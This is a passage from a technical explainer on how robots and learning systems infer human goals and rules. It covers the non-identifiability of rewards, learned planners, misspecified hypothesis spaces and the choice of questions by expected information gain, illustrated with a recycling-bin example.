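| *Greedy*: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | likes tea and chooses it |
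| *Anti-greedy*: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | prefers coffee but chooses backwards |

Most people would give the greedy explanation for a single choice of drink, but it becomes absurd when it has to cover everything the person does. The reward function then gives a point for every action as an end in itself, including losing keys and throwing half-full bottles into the bin. A robot that maximised this reward would copy every mistake. With the anti-greedy pair, it would do anything except what the person does, and with the indifferent pair it would have no reason to prefer any action.

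A robot that doesn't know a person's reward function can incur high *regret*, the difference between the best possible total reward and the total reward its policy earns. Suppose a robot must serve one drink, and the person's reward is either 1 for tea and −1 for coffee or the reverse. If the robot always serves tea, it risks a regret of 2, the largest possible. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 in both cases, and no other policy has a lower worst-case expected regret. Armstrong and Mindermann use a general version of this result by Tom Everitt and colleagues: whatever the robot does, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret.

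### Why simplicity does not help

The no-free-lunch theorem for learning loses its force once a learner may favour simple rules. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their own result survives this. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written $K(x)$ here. The argument has three steps:

1. Any compatible pair contains the policy, because running the planner on the reward function produces it. The program for this is short, so $K(\pi) \le K(p, R) + c_1$ for some small number $c_1$.
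2. A short program can also turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the indifferent pair, it only has to wrap the policy in a planner that ignores its input and add a reward of zero. Therefore $K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(\pi) + c_2$.
3. Together, these give $K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(p, R) + c_1 + c_2$ for every compatible pair, including the one that describes the person correctly.

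The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations of anything a person does.

A separate argument concerns opposites. For any planner $p$, define the negated planner $-p$ as the one that does for each reward function what $p$ would do for its negative, so $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

The pair $(-p, -R)$ produces exactly the same behaviour as $(p, R)$, and its description is only two minus signs longer. The explanation that a person wants half-full bottles kept out but gets careless when rushed is about as simple as its mirror image, in which the person wants them in and nearly always acts against their own wishes. The exponential formula has the same symmetry, because $\exp(\beta R)$ stays the same when both $\beta$ and $R$ change sign. Requiring $\beta$ to be positive rules out the mirror image by assumption.

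These arguments show that simplicity cannot pick out the sensible explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann further conjecture that simplicity counts against it. One of their reasons is that a sensible planner has to contain a lot of detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include the strength of each such effect in each situation. People also disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, and the same person's answers can change with the order of the questions. A specific judgement about someone's rationality therefore seems to require information that their behaviour does not contain.

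This is plausible, but it depends on how much of that detail one could compute from the policy. Even without the conjecture, the conclusion about opposites holds and is a serious problem.

### How far the result reaches

As with "plastic" and "plass", what counts as simple depends on the language. One can invent a programming language in which the sensible pair has a one-character program and the others have extremely long ones. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out by considering only "reasonable" languages, which have short programs for operations such as applying a planner to a reward function or negating both. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but the operations they need are so basic that excluding them would look like choosing the answer in advance.

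A designer sometimes wants to choose the answer in advance. A language model is pretrained on countless explanations of people's behaviour, in which people usually drink tea because they like it. The model may well favour that explanation over the backwards one. This would not refute the theorem, because the preference would come from the assumptions of the people who wrote the text.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length does not help, because the indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but one could still meet this requirement by dividing all situations into two groups and using the indifferent pair for one and the greedy pair for the other.

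It might also seem unrealistic that the learner knows the whole policy, since a real robot sees only a few demonstrations. But less data would not normally make the problem easier. Whatever policy the robot predicts from its demonstrations, it can build the three degenerate pairs from that policy, and they will predict exactly the same actions. Asking the person does not escape the problem either, because an answer is also an action. Somebody who always chooses backwards might answer backwards too. (Questions are still useful once the robot assumes that people usually answer truthfully.)

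Evidence about how the person reaches a decision might help more. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She may want to win his money, or to lose to him because she is attracted to him and hopes to flatter him. If she wants to win, she stays in because her cards give her a good chance of winning. If she wants to lose, she stays in because Bob's confidence suggests that she will probably lose. Her action is the same in both cases, but anyone who could read her decision procedure would see the difference. They would have to know what each part of it represents, which is much harder for a brain than for a program with named variables.

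According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the learner needs a *normative assumption*, an assumption about which reward functions are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, that nobody can deduce from observed behaviour alone. "People usually choose the drink they prefer" and a positive $\beta$ are both normative assumptions. "The person takes tea every morning" is not, since the robot can check it by watching. People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes and often agree, so they must share many such assumptions. Under this result, a learner can still infer goals from behaviour, as long as the designer first supplies some of these assumptions.

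### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tested how well a learner can infer a person's goals with only a few assumptions of this kind. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments. They also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner is given the person's goals in some of the tasks.

The tests used simulated people on random 14-by-14 grids, with seven squares that gave positive or negative rewards. Each move had some chance of slipping sideways. One kind of simulated person planned optimally, and five others had systematic faults. For example, a short-sighted one saw only nearby rewards, and an overconfident one underestimated the risk of slipping. Each kind also had a noisy version, making 12 in total.

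The learner represented the planner as a neural network, which took a map and a reward function and produced a policy. It had 8,000 demonstrated policies to work with and used them in one of these ways:

- *Known goals.* The researchers revealed the rewards for 7,000 of the policies. The learner trained the planner on those, then kept it fixed while working out the rewards for the other 1,000.
- *Nearly optimal.* The learner first trained the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent. It then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.
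- *No starting point.* The learner adjusted both together from the beginning.

For comparison, two further versions trained the planner only on simulated optimal or noisily rational agents and did not adapt it to the demonstrator. The researchers then computed an optimal plan for each inferred reward and measured how much of the maximum true reward that plan earned. They also tested how well each version predicted the demonstrator's actions after the walls had moved.

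| Treatment of the planner | True reward earned, average over 12 demonstrators | Actions predicted, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assumed noisily rational | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learned, known goals | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learned, nearly optimal at the start | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learned, no starting point | 2.6% | 72.4% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than either fixed assumption. The version in the last row predicted actions best but inferred almost worthless rewards. It was also the best predictor for each of the other 11 demonstrators. This is what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument when nothing constrains the planner to sensible behaviour.

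Using a neural network also lost some reward, because the network only approximated good planning. When the researchers replaced it with an almost exact calculation of optimal planning, they recovered 98.1% of the reward for the optimal demonstrator, compared with 87% to 89% for the main learned planners. They conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the planner. Their figures support this for all six demonstrators without noise, including the five with systematic faults, but not for the noisy version of the optimal demonstrator. There, the almost exact calculation earned only 8.7%, while the learned planners earned about 91%.

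Shah and colleagues call for a middle ground between flexible learning and built-in knowledge of human errors. Their results support this, since the successful versions all relied on some assumption about the person. However, the evidence comes only from small simulated worlds, and 8,000 policies is far more than anyone would demonstrate at a bin. All the versions also assume that a person plans the same way in different tasks, which may not be true of real people.

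### Restricting the goals or the demonstrator

Another approach gives up on recovering the true reward and aims only to do as well as the person. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, study this for tasks with a single step, such as answering a question that has many acceptable answers. They compare two restrictions:

- A *demonstrator-class* assumption limits the policies that the person might follow. It is a claim about which acceptable answers the person tends to give.
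- A *reward-class* assumption limits the reward functions that might be correct. It is a claim about what makes an answer acceptable, and the person may choose among acceptable answers in any way.

The number of possible demonstrators grows quickly with the number of questions. With ten questions and three acceptable answers to each, a single reward function allows $7^{10}$, or about 282 million, possible policies, even if the person always chooses evenly among one or more of the acceptable answers. Joshi and colleagues show that if the person always acts optimally, a small reward class is a strictly weaker assumption than a small demonstrator class.

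But it requires a different learning method. Maximum likelihood, the standard method, selects the policy that makes the demonstrations most probable. Suppose the person's true goal accepts ten answers, another candidate goal accepts nine, and the two share only one answer, which the person always gives. A learner that assumes people are equally likely to give any acceptable answer will prefer the second goal, because 1/9 is greater than 1/10. If it then picks at random from that goal's nine answers, it will be wrong eight times out of nine, however many examples it sees. Here again the learner is applying the size principle, which fails because the examples are not random draws.

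Joshi and colleagues' method considers all the fitting reward functions together. In the simplest case, every answer is right or wrong and the person is always right:

1. Give each candidate reward function a weight of 1.
2. For each new question, give the answer with the largest total weight behind it.
3. Look at the person's answer, and set the weight to zero for every candidate that would count it as wrong.
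4. Double the weight of every remaining candidate that would count the learner's own answer as wrong.

The learner makes at most $\log_2 |\mathcal{R}|$ mistakes, where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidates, even though it never finds out whether its answers were right. The learner chooses the answer with the most weight, so the doubling adds no more weight than the elimination removes, and the total never rises. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true reward function. After $M$ mistakes this weight is $2^M$, which cannot exceed the original total of $|\mathcal{R}|$. With 243 candidates, the learner makes at most seven mistakes, whereas the guarantee for an ordinary majority vote allows up to 242.

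This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the guarantee only compares the learner with the person. If someone prefers coffee but always takes tea because they choose the opposite of what they prefer, a robot that serves tea has matched them perfectly. The method cannot correct the person's systematic errors, so it suits cases where their answers are good enough to serve as the standard, such as expert solutions to mathematics problems.

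### People who are still learning

The discussion so far has assumed that the person's planner stays the same. But people often improve while someone is watching them, or are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. An assistant that treats the early choices as considered ones will draw the wrong conclusions about what the person likes.

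They examine two models of such a person. One is a *no-regret* learner, who may choose badly at first but whose average shortfall from the best fixed choice shrinks to zero over time. In simple repeated choices, an assistant can find this person's best option by assuming they most prefer whatever they chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the assistant's total shortfall is then at most one unit greater than the person's.

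The assistant cannot learn much else from this person. Someone who takes tea every day from the start has no regret whether they like only tea or like all drinks equally, so if the tea runs out, the assistant cannot tell whether coffee will do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can reliably estimate the full reward function from a no-regret learner.

Their other model describes a person who chooses by the exponential formula, using estimates of the reward that gradually approach the truth. This person keeps making mistakes, and the mistakes show how much more they value one option than another. Suppose that in the long run they take tea 60% of the time, coffee 30% and juice 10%. If $\beta = 1$, tea is worth $\ln 2$, or about 0.7, more than coffee, and coffee is worth $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, more than juice. The assistant can therefore tell that it should offer coffee when there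 is no tea. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that under suitable conditions, such as the person learning fast enough, the average error of the assistant's estimates shrinks over time.

The extra information comes entirely from the assumption about how people make mistakes. If $\beta$ were really 2, both differences would be half as large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real people are not perfectly Boltzmann-rational and leave better models of human limits to future work. Their results therefore show how much a designer gains from a strong assumption about the planner, but they give little reason to believe this particular assumption.

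### Inferring goals from other goals

People have many goals that they never get a chance to demonstrate, so even a perfect model of how they plan would not reveal all their goals. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in one's bedroom. Most people have never acted on this preference, yet anyone can guess that they have it. He calls the task of predicting such preferences the *value generalisation problem*.

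He argues that human values are much less messy than they look, because people want many things for the sake of others. Nobody wants a scorpion nearby because most people want to stay healthy. If $r(o)$ is the value that a person gives to outcome $o$ for its own sake, its total value is

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Impact}(o, x_i).$$

The impact of $o$ on another outcome $x_i$ is the expected value of $x_i$ happening or not happening if $o$ occurs, minus the same expected value if $o$ does not occur. Both expected values use the person's own beliefs about the probabilities.

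Suppose that Miriam, whom de Font-Reaulx imagines getting a flu vaccination, values having the flu at −50 and not having it at 0, and believes that the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. The impact of vaccination is then $-2 - (-5) = 3$. If the injection itself is worth −1 to her, getting vaccinated has a total value of 2. An assistant that infers only a reward for vaccination has missed that she wants to avoid the flu, and could not predict that she would also avoid a coughing colleague.

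The same reasoning could help the robot at the recycling bin. If it works out that the person keeps half-full bottles out because spilled drink spoils the other recycling, it can infer, without a demonstration, that they would also keep out a greasy pizza box. The robot would need features that describe spills and grease, and would have to know what the person believes about recycling.

De Font-Reaulx makes a good case that many human values have this structure, and that a bare list of rewards hides it. It is less clear that knowing the structure makes the problem tractable. The structure explains the scorpion example in terms of health, but the robot still has to find out which things the person values for their own sake and how they trade them off. He also assumes that people's values follow sensibly from their beliefs and their more basic values. This is another assumption about the planner,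 so it faces the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. The paper proposes a framework and does not test it on data.

He leaves open what an AI should do when a value rests on a false belief, as when someone smokes only because they think it is harmless. The person at the bin might likewise keep out every bottle with a lid because they wrongly believe the recycling plant cannot process lids. A robot that inferred this false belief would still have to decide whether to follow the person's rule or their reason for it.

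## Testing whether the intended behaviour is in the hypothesis space

A hypothesis space is *misspecified* if it contains neither the intended behaviour nor anything close to it. Sometimes the examples show this immediately. In other cases, only one hypothesis fits all the examples, and the learner becomes certain of it even though it is wrong.

Suppose the robot moves to a second household, where the intended rule is to bin anything "plastic or empty". This rule covers 24 of the 32 kinds of object. The robot still considers only the 243 "and"-rules, none of which matches the intended rule. The closest are "plastic", "empty" and "everything", each wrong about eight kinds.

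### A visible error and a hidden one

The five digits again stand for plastic, empty, transparent, lidded and large. Suppose the person shows the robot these objects:

- 10000, a small, full plastic pot, which goes in;
- 01000, a small, empty tin, which goes in;
- 00000, a small, full tin, which stays out.

The first two objects differ in whether they are plastic and whether they are empty, so an "and"-rule that accepts both objects cannot mention either feature. Eight "and"-rules accept both objects, but all eight also accept the full tin. No rule is left, so either the hypothesis space is wrong or the person made a mistake.

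Now suppose the person shows a large, empty, transparent plastic box with a lid (11111) instead of the empty tin. Only "plastic" and "everything" accept both the pot and the box, and the full tin eliminates "everything", so the robot is certain the rule is "plastic". It will keep all eight kinds of empty, non-plastic object out of the bin, and nothing in the three examples suggests a problem.

The error stays hidden until the person puts one of those eight kinds in the bin. If all kinds are equally common, the chance that ten more random objects include none of those eight is $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%. If only one object in 100 is empty and not plastic, the chance is about 90%.

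### Why uncertainty within the space does not help

A robot that assigns a probability to each hypothesis can make the same mistake. Bayes' rule makes the probabilities of the hypotheses in the space add up to one, however badly they all fit the examples, so the probabilities only show how the hypotheses compare with each other, not whether any of them is right.

For example, suppose the robot assumes that the person sorts 5% of objects wrongly, but the person sorts one object of each kind and makes no mistakes. The rules "plastic", "empty" and "everything" each get eight of the 32 objects wrong, and every other "and"-rule gets at least 16 wrong. With the earlier prior, which halves for each extra condition, the robot gives "everything" a probability of 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. All three rules are wrong, and the robot is uncertain only about which of them to choose.

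Each of the three rules misses eight of the 32 objects. If one of the rules were correct, a person who sorts 5% of objects wrongly would miss 1.6 on average, and eight or more only about once in 7,200 tries. But the three rules fit equally badly, so the poor fit doesn't change their relative probabilities. A robot that estimated the error rate instead of assuming it would get 25%, five times the assumed rate.

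### Low β under every goal

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to goals. Designers usually fix $\beta$, which measures how reliably a person picks the better options, but here the robot infers it together with the goal.

The robot describes a trajectory $\xi$ by its features $\Phi(\xi)$, such as its total distance from the table. A goal is a list of weights $\theta$, and the cost of the trajectory is $\theta^\top\Phi(\xi)$. After a demonstration, the robot updates its joint belief $b(\theta, \beta)$:

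$$b'(\theta, \beta) \propto \frac{\exp(-\beta\,\theta^\top\Phi(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi'}\exp(-\beta\,\theta^\top\Phi(\xi'))}\; b(\theta, \beta).$$

The weights always have length one, because otherwise doubling $\theta$ and halving $\beta$ would leave the predictions the same.

Suppose the robot considers only efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop, and the person takes a detour to keep a cup of coffee away from their own body. For any weights the robot tries, other trajectories score much better than the detour, so a high $\beta$ makes the detour extremely unlikely. The detour is most probable when $\beta$ is close to zero and all trajectories are about equally likely. If this happens for every $\theta$, the person's goal is probably missing from the hypothesis space, and the robot can report the problem. A $\beta$ near zero also means the demonstration barely changes the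 robot's beliefs about $\theta$.

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot compared 19 combinations of weights and nine values of $\beta$, from 0.01 to 100.

| What people tried to do | In the robot's space? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | Right goal with high β in 10 of 12 demonstrations |
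| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low β for every goal |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | "Avoid the laptop" with high β in some demonstrations |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear goal from one demonstration, right goal from all 12 |

From the new starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, which produced a hidden error. Other people ignored the laptop and took a direct path, which gave low $\beta$ for every goal. With all 12 demonstrations, the robot was less confident than when people were actually avoiding the laptop.

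The table task shows that a poor fit does not always mean the goal is missing from the hypothesis space. The optimal trajectory moves the cup straight down and then keeps it just above the table, but most people lowered it gradually.

### Learning less from corrections

People can also correct a robot by pushing it while it works. The full calculation is too slow for this, so Bobu and colleagues estimate $\beta$ from how efficient the push was:

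$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}.$$

Here $u$ is the push, $u^*$ is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's features in the same way, $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily effort is penalised. If someone pushes mostly sideways and the arm moves slightly closer to the table, the push was an inefficient way to change that distance, so $\hat\beta$ is low and the person probably had something else in mind.

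The researchers collected single corrections from another 12 people and used them to learn which values of $\hat\beta$ are typical when the robot's hypothesis space includes the relevant feature and when it does not. The robot can then estimate the probability that a new correction concerns a feature in its hypothesis space, and change its weights less when that probability is low.

In the main user study, 12 people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. Each problem had one task in which the robot's model included the relevant feature and one in which it did not. Every participant used both a robot with a fixed $\beta$ and one that estimated $\beta$.

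When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated $\beta$ ended up significantly closer to the desired features ($p = 0.001$), and its weights changed less during learning ($p = 0.0025$). When the feature was included, neither measure differed significantly. Participants reported less unintended learning with the estimated $\beta$ ($p = 0.0046$), but no significant difference in whether the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted.

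These results are good evidence that a robot can avoid learning the wrong lesson from a correction, but they do not show that it can learn the intended behaviour. A robot with no feature for the cup's angle cannot learn to hold the cup upright. The study was also small, with mostly technical participants and only a few features.

According to Bobu and colleagues, their method's biggest limitation is that a robot can mistake a missing goal for slight noise. This is more likely in an expressive space, where some wrong hypothesis will often fit reasonably well. In the bin example, the extreme case is the space of all $2^{32}$ rules, where some rule fits any set of consistent answers. A robot with an expressive space therefore needs more examples, and more varied ones, to detect a poor fit.

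The method also cannot distinguish a goal missing from the hypothesis space from a wrong model of the person. Suppose someone in the first household, where the rule is "plastic and empty", mistakes half-full opaque pots for empty ones. They put a half-full opaque pot (10000) and an empty transparent one (11100) in the bin, but keep a half-full transparent one (10100) out. No "and"-rule fits these examples, although the intended rule is an "and"-rule.

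### Teaching the robot a new feature

One way to repair a hypothesis space is to add the missing feature. If the robot in the second household had a feature for "plastic or empty", an "and"-rule with one condition could express the intended behaviour. Six features give at most 729 "and"-rules, so the earlier bound rises from 85 examples to 96. Allowing an "or" between any two "and"-rules instead would raise it from 85 to 133.

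Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, let the person teach the feature directly:

1. If a correction gives a $\hat\beta$ below a threshold, the robot asks for *feature traces*.
2. The person moves the arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above the laptop outwards. They repeat this in several directions.
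3. Each trace shows that earlier positions have higher values than later ones. A trace with 31 positions therefore gives 465 comparisons, and a neural network learns a feature that agrees with them.
4. The robot adds the feature with a weight of zero, then uses the original correction to adjust the weight.

Experts taught six features to a real robot arm. Four traces were enough for simple features, such as distance from the table, but more complicated features needed more. The researchers then removed one relevant feature from the robot's list in each of three tasks. They compared learning from feature traces with deep inverse reinforcement learning, which learns a reward from the raw positions of the joints and objects plus the known features. The rewards learned with feature traces were closer to the true rewards at every amount of data, even though the competing method received more data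 points.

Twelve people who were new to the method also taught features in a simulator. When only one feature was missing, their features still led to better rewards than the competing method, which had expert demonstrations from the physical arm. When the robot had to build the whole reward from these noisier features, they gave no reliable advantage. The approach therefore seems most useful for adding a missing feature to a list that is already mostly right.

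All the participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach. It is less clear whether people could work out for themselves which features the robot is missing, or how they would demonstrate one as abstract as comfort.

### Describing the missing feature in words

Saying what matters is often easier than demonstrating it. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) introduces ALGAE, which uses a language model to add missing features, one after another if necessary. *Masked IRL* (2025) instead uses a language model to identify, from the instruction, which parts of the situation are irrelevant. Training then encourages the reward to ignore those parts.

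*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) combines both kinds of edit in a system called FLEX. Suppose a robot carries coffee too close to a laptop and the user says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX processes the correction in three steps:

1. *Add.* A language model checks whether the existing features cover the correction. If not, it proposes a new one, such as distance from the laptop, and writes code to calculate it.
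2. *Generalise.* The model identifies the broader intention and can widen the feature to cover all electronic devices.
3. *Mask.* It decides which features are irrelevant, such as distance from a wooden bowl, and removes them.

The robot then uses demonstrations to learn how much each remaining feature matters.

The researchers tested FLEX in small grid worlds where the robot started with the wrong features. The table gives the robot's reward in four of the seven scenarios, scaled from 0 for the worst possible behaviour to 1 for the best. All the methods used GPT-4o.

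| Method | Needs a new feature | Needs a broader feature | Needs a feature removed | Needs all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Removing features from a long list | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| One request for a new list | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The researchers designed the scenarios around the three edits, so methods that make only one kind of edit were likely to struggle with some scenarios. The third row is a fairer comparison because its single request lets the model make any kind of edit. Its scores varied a lot, which suggests that separate steps help, at least with GPT-4o, though a newer model might need them less.

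The advantage also lasted through a series of five corrections to a simulated arm, with different objects at each stage. The other methods did worse as irrelevant features accumulated. In a separateFLEX study, 12 participants rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE and the removal method for understanding their intent. The researchers had chosen the preferences in advance, and all were sensible, such as keeping coffee away from electronics.

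According to the paper, FLEX fails when a preference is personal or counterintuitive. Someone at the bin might say, "That tin should have gone in," because the tin was empty. A language model could easily add the feature "metal" instead of "empty", since so many recycling instructions mention metal. The removal step carries a similar risk, because a feature that seems irrelevant to one correction may matter later.

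A feature can also be on the list of candidates but poorly demonstrated. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady if they are optimising it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same variation to choose questions. This works only for features the robot can already measure, and the second paper explicitly assumes that the list of candidates is given.

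### How the person sees the task

A robot can have the right goal in its hypothesis space and still infer the wrong one because the person understands the situation differently than the robot does. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, imagine Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by walking through an unlocked building. If she does not know the building is unlocked, she will go to the restaurant, and an observer who assumes she knows will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

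Rane and colleagues call a person's simplified picture of a task a *construal*. If $T$ describes how actions really change the situation and $\tilde{T}$ is the person's version, the observer can infer $\tilde{T}$ together with the reward $R$ from a path $\zeta$:

$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})\,P(R, \tilde{T}).$$

They also give an upper bound on the difference in total reward between the policies an observer would infer with and without construals:

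$$\frac{\gamma\,|R|_{\max}}{(1 - \gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,a}\lVert T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde{T}(\cdot \mid s,a)\rVert_1.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and no reward is larger than 1, the bound is 90 times the largest mismatch between $T$ and $\tilde{T}$, although the total discounted reward cannot exceed 10. A small mismatch could therefore cause a large loss of reward, but the bound does not show that it usually does.

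The researchers tested this in mazes with a pink goal, a yellow goal and large blocks. Some squares in the blocks were light blue "notches" that people could walk through. In the hardest case, a simulated person preferred pink but treated the notches as walls. This person reached pink in one maze but went to yellow in the other two, where the only way to pink was through a notch. A learner that inferred only the reward was confident that the person preferred yellow, while the joint learner correctly inferred a preference for pink.

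This error was also hidden, because the wrong preference explained most of the paths. The joint learner avoided it because the designers had included the possibility that someone ignores notches. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that such a simple, hand-written list would not be enough in the real world, where people might overlook countless features.

They then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked which goal each walker preferred. In the hardest case, 70% answered correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. People's average answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint learner's and 0.757 with the reward-only learner's, though each figure rests on only four cases. The instructions warned participants that walkers might overlook the notches, so the experiment is good evidence that people can reason about construals when prompted, but weaker evidence that they do so spontaneously.

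The same approach could help with the half-full opaque pots. If the robot allows that the person may mistake opaque objects for empty ones, "plastic and empty" fits all three examples, and the robot does not need to change its space of rules.

### Three tests for a designer

*New cases can separate rival rules.* A high score on random objects can hide a wrong rule. A more useful test starts with the full tin that stayed out of the bin and changes one feature at a time. One of the resulting objects is the empty tin. When the person puts it in the bin, no "and"-rule fits all the examples, which exposes the error. Changing one feature at a time would not be enough if the intended rule were "plastic, or else both empty and large". To detect the error then, the designer would need up to six more objects, each differing from the full tin in two of the four features other than plastic. For a robot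 arm, moving the laptop or changing the starting position can separate features that usually occur together.

*Check how well the best hypothesis fits.* The designer can compare the best rule's errors with the person's own inconsistency. Suppose someone sorts the same 100 objects twice and changes their answer for four of them. If the mistakes are independent, they make one about 2% of the time, so a best rule that misses 25% is probably missing something important. (A systematic human error would appear in both rounds, so this comparison would not detect it.)

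*The designer can fit a larger space to the same examples.* The space of rules that join two "and"-rules with "or" contains both "plastic" and "plastic or empty", and both fit the pot, the box and the full tin. They classify the empty tin differently, so it is a good case to test next. With enough examples, the designer can also compare how well the two spaces predict new objects, and switch to the larger one if it is clearly better. Bobu and colleagues suggested in 2020 that a robot could do something similar by moving to a more expressive space whenever $\beta$ is very low for every goal.

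The larger space can also be misspecified. If the intended rule were "an odd number of the five features", the best "and"-rule would be wrong about 15 of the 32 kinds and the best rule in the larger space about 14. Comparing the two would reveal almost nothing, but both would obviously fit poorly.

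## Asking, abstaining or acting when several hypotheses remain

Suppose the robot is back in the first household, where the intended rule is "plastic and empty". The person has put two objects in the bin: the small, empty plastic pot (11000) and the large, empty, transparent plastic box with a lid (11111). As before, this leaves four "and"-rules: "everything", "plastic", "empty" and "plastic and empty". The robot now picks up a small plastic pot that is full. It could ask where the pot goes, leave it for the person to sort, or choose the action that would do the least harm if wrong.

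The full pot is a good object to ask about because two of the rules put it in the bin and two keep it out. When the person keeps it out, "empty" and "plastic and empty" remain. An empty tin separates those two, so a second answer settles the rule. (The same two questions would have worked for any of the four rules.)

### Choosing a question by its expected information

Other questions would be less useful. All four rules accept every empty plastic object, so asking about another one would eliminate none of them. Only the rule "everything" accepts a full tin, so the likely answer, "no", would eliminate just that rule.

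*Expected information gain* turns this comparison into numbers. The learner's uncertainty is the entropy of its probabilities, $H = -\sum_h P(h)\log_2 P(h)$, which is two bits for four equally likely rules. The gain from asking about object $x$ is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer $y$:

$$G(x) = H[P(h \mid D)] - \sum_y P(y \mid x, D)\, H[P(h \mid D, x, y)].$$

If every rule gives a definite answer to a question, the expected information gained by asking it equals the entropy of the answer. The best question is therefore the one whose answer is hardest to predict, and a yes-or-no question yields at most one bit.

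| Object to ask about | Gain if the four rules are equally likely | Gain if each condition halves a rule's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Another empty plastic object | 0 | 0 |
| Full plastic pot | 1 | 0.92 |
| Empty tin | 1 | 0.92 |
| Full tin | 0.81 | 0.99 |

In the last column, "everything" has a probability of 4/9, "plastic" and "empty" have 2/9 each, and "plastic and empty" has 1/9. The full tin becomes the best first question because it tests a rule with nearly half the probability. If the prior is accurate, starting with the full tin identifies the rule in 1.9 questions on average instead of two. It takes three questions if the rule is "plastic and empty".

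### Asking about Python programs

The robot can list its four rules, but nobody can list all the Python programs that fit a few examples. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, use a language model as the prior over programs and choose questions as follows:

1. Draw 64 test inputs of the kind the program should handle.
2. Show the language model the starting examples and have it write 64 programs.
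3. Run every program on every test input, and group the programs that give the same outputs. (No general procedure can decide whether two programs agree on all possible inputs, so agreement on the test inputs has to do.)
4. Ask the user for the correct output on the test input with the highest expected information gain, and discard the programs that get it wrong.
5. Stop when one group has more than half of the probability, and return a program from it.

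If too few programs remain, the model writes new ones from a prompt that includes the answers so far. The new prompt makes some programs more likely than they were under the original prior, so the method reweights the programs to compensate.

Let $p$ be the prior probability of the group that contains the correct program, and suppose it is at most 1/2. Let $\gamma$ be the number of bits that every question is guaranteed to yield, even if the user gives the most predictable answer. Then the number of questions $T$ satisfies

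$$T \le \left\lfloor \frac{1}{\gamma}\log_2\frac{1}{2p} \right\rfloor + 1.$$

The proof tracks the probability of the correct group. An answer that had probability $q$ multiplies the group's probability by $1/q$, which is at least $2^\gamma$. After enough answers, the group's probability must exceed 1/2, and the method stops by then.

For the four equally likely rules at the bin, $p = 1/4$ and $\gamma = 1$, so the bound is two questions. When each question guarantees one bit, each halving of $p$ adds one question, so the bound is ten if the correct group starts with a probability of one in 1,024 and 20 if it starts at about one in a million. If each question guarantees only half a bit, the bound for one in 1,024 rises from ten to 19.

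Asking also needs fewer labels than watching random examples. By the earlier bound for uneven priors, a rule with a prior of 1/4 needs 44 random examples for at most 10% error with 95% confidence. The new method still needs 44 test inputs for that guarantee, but the person has to label only two of them.

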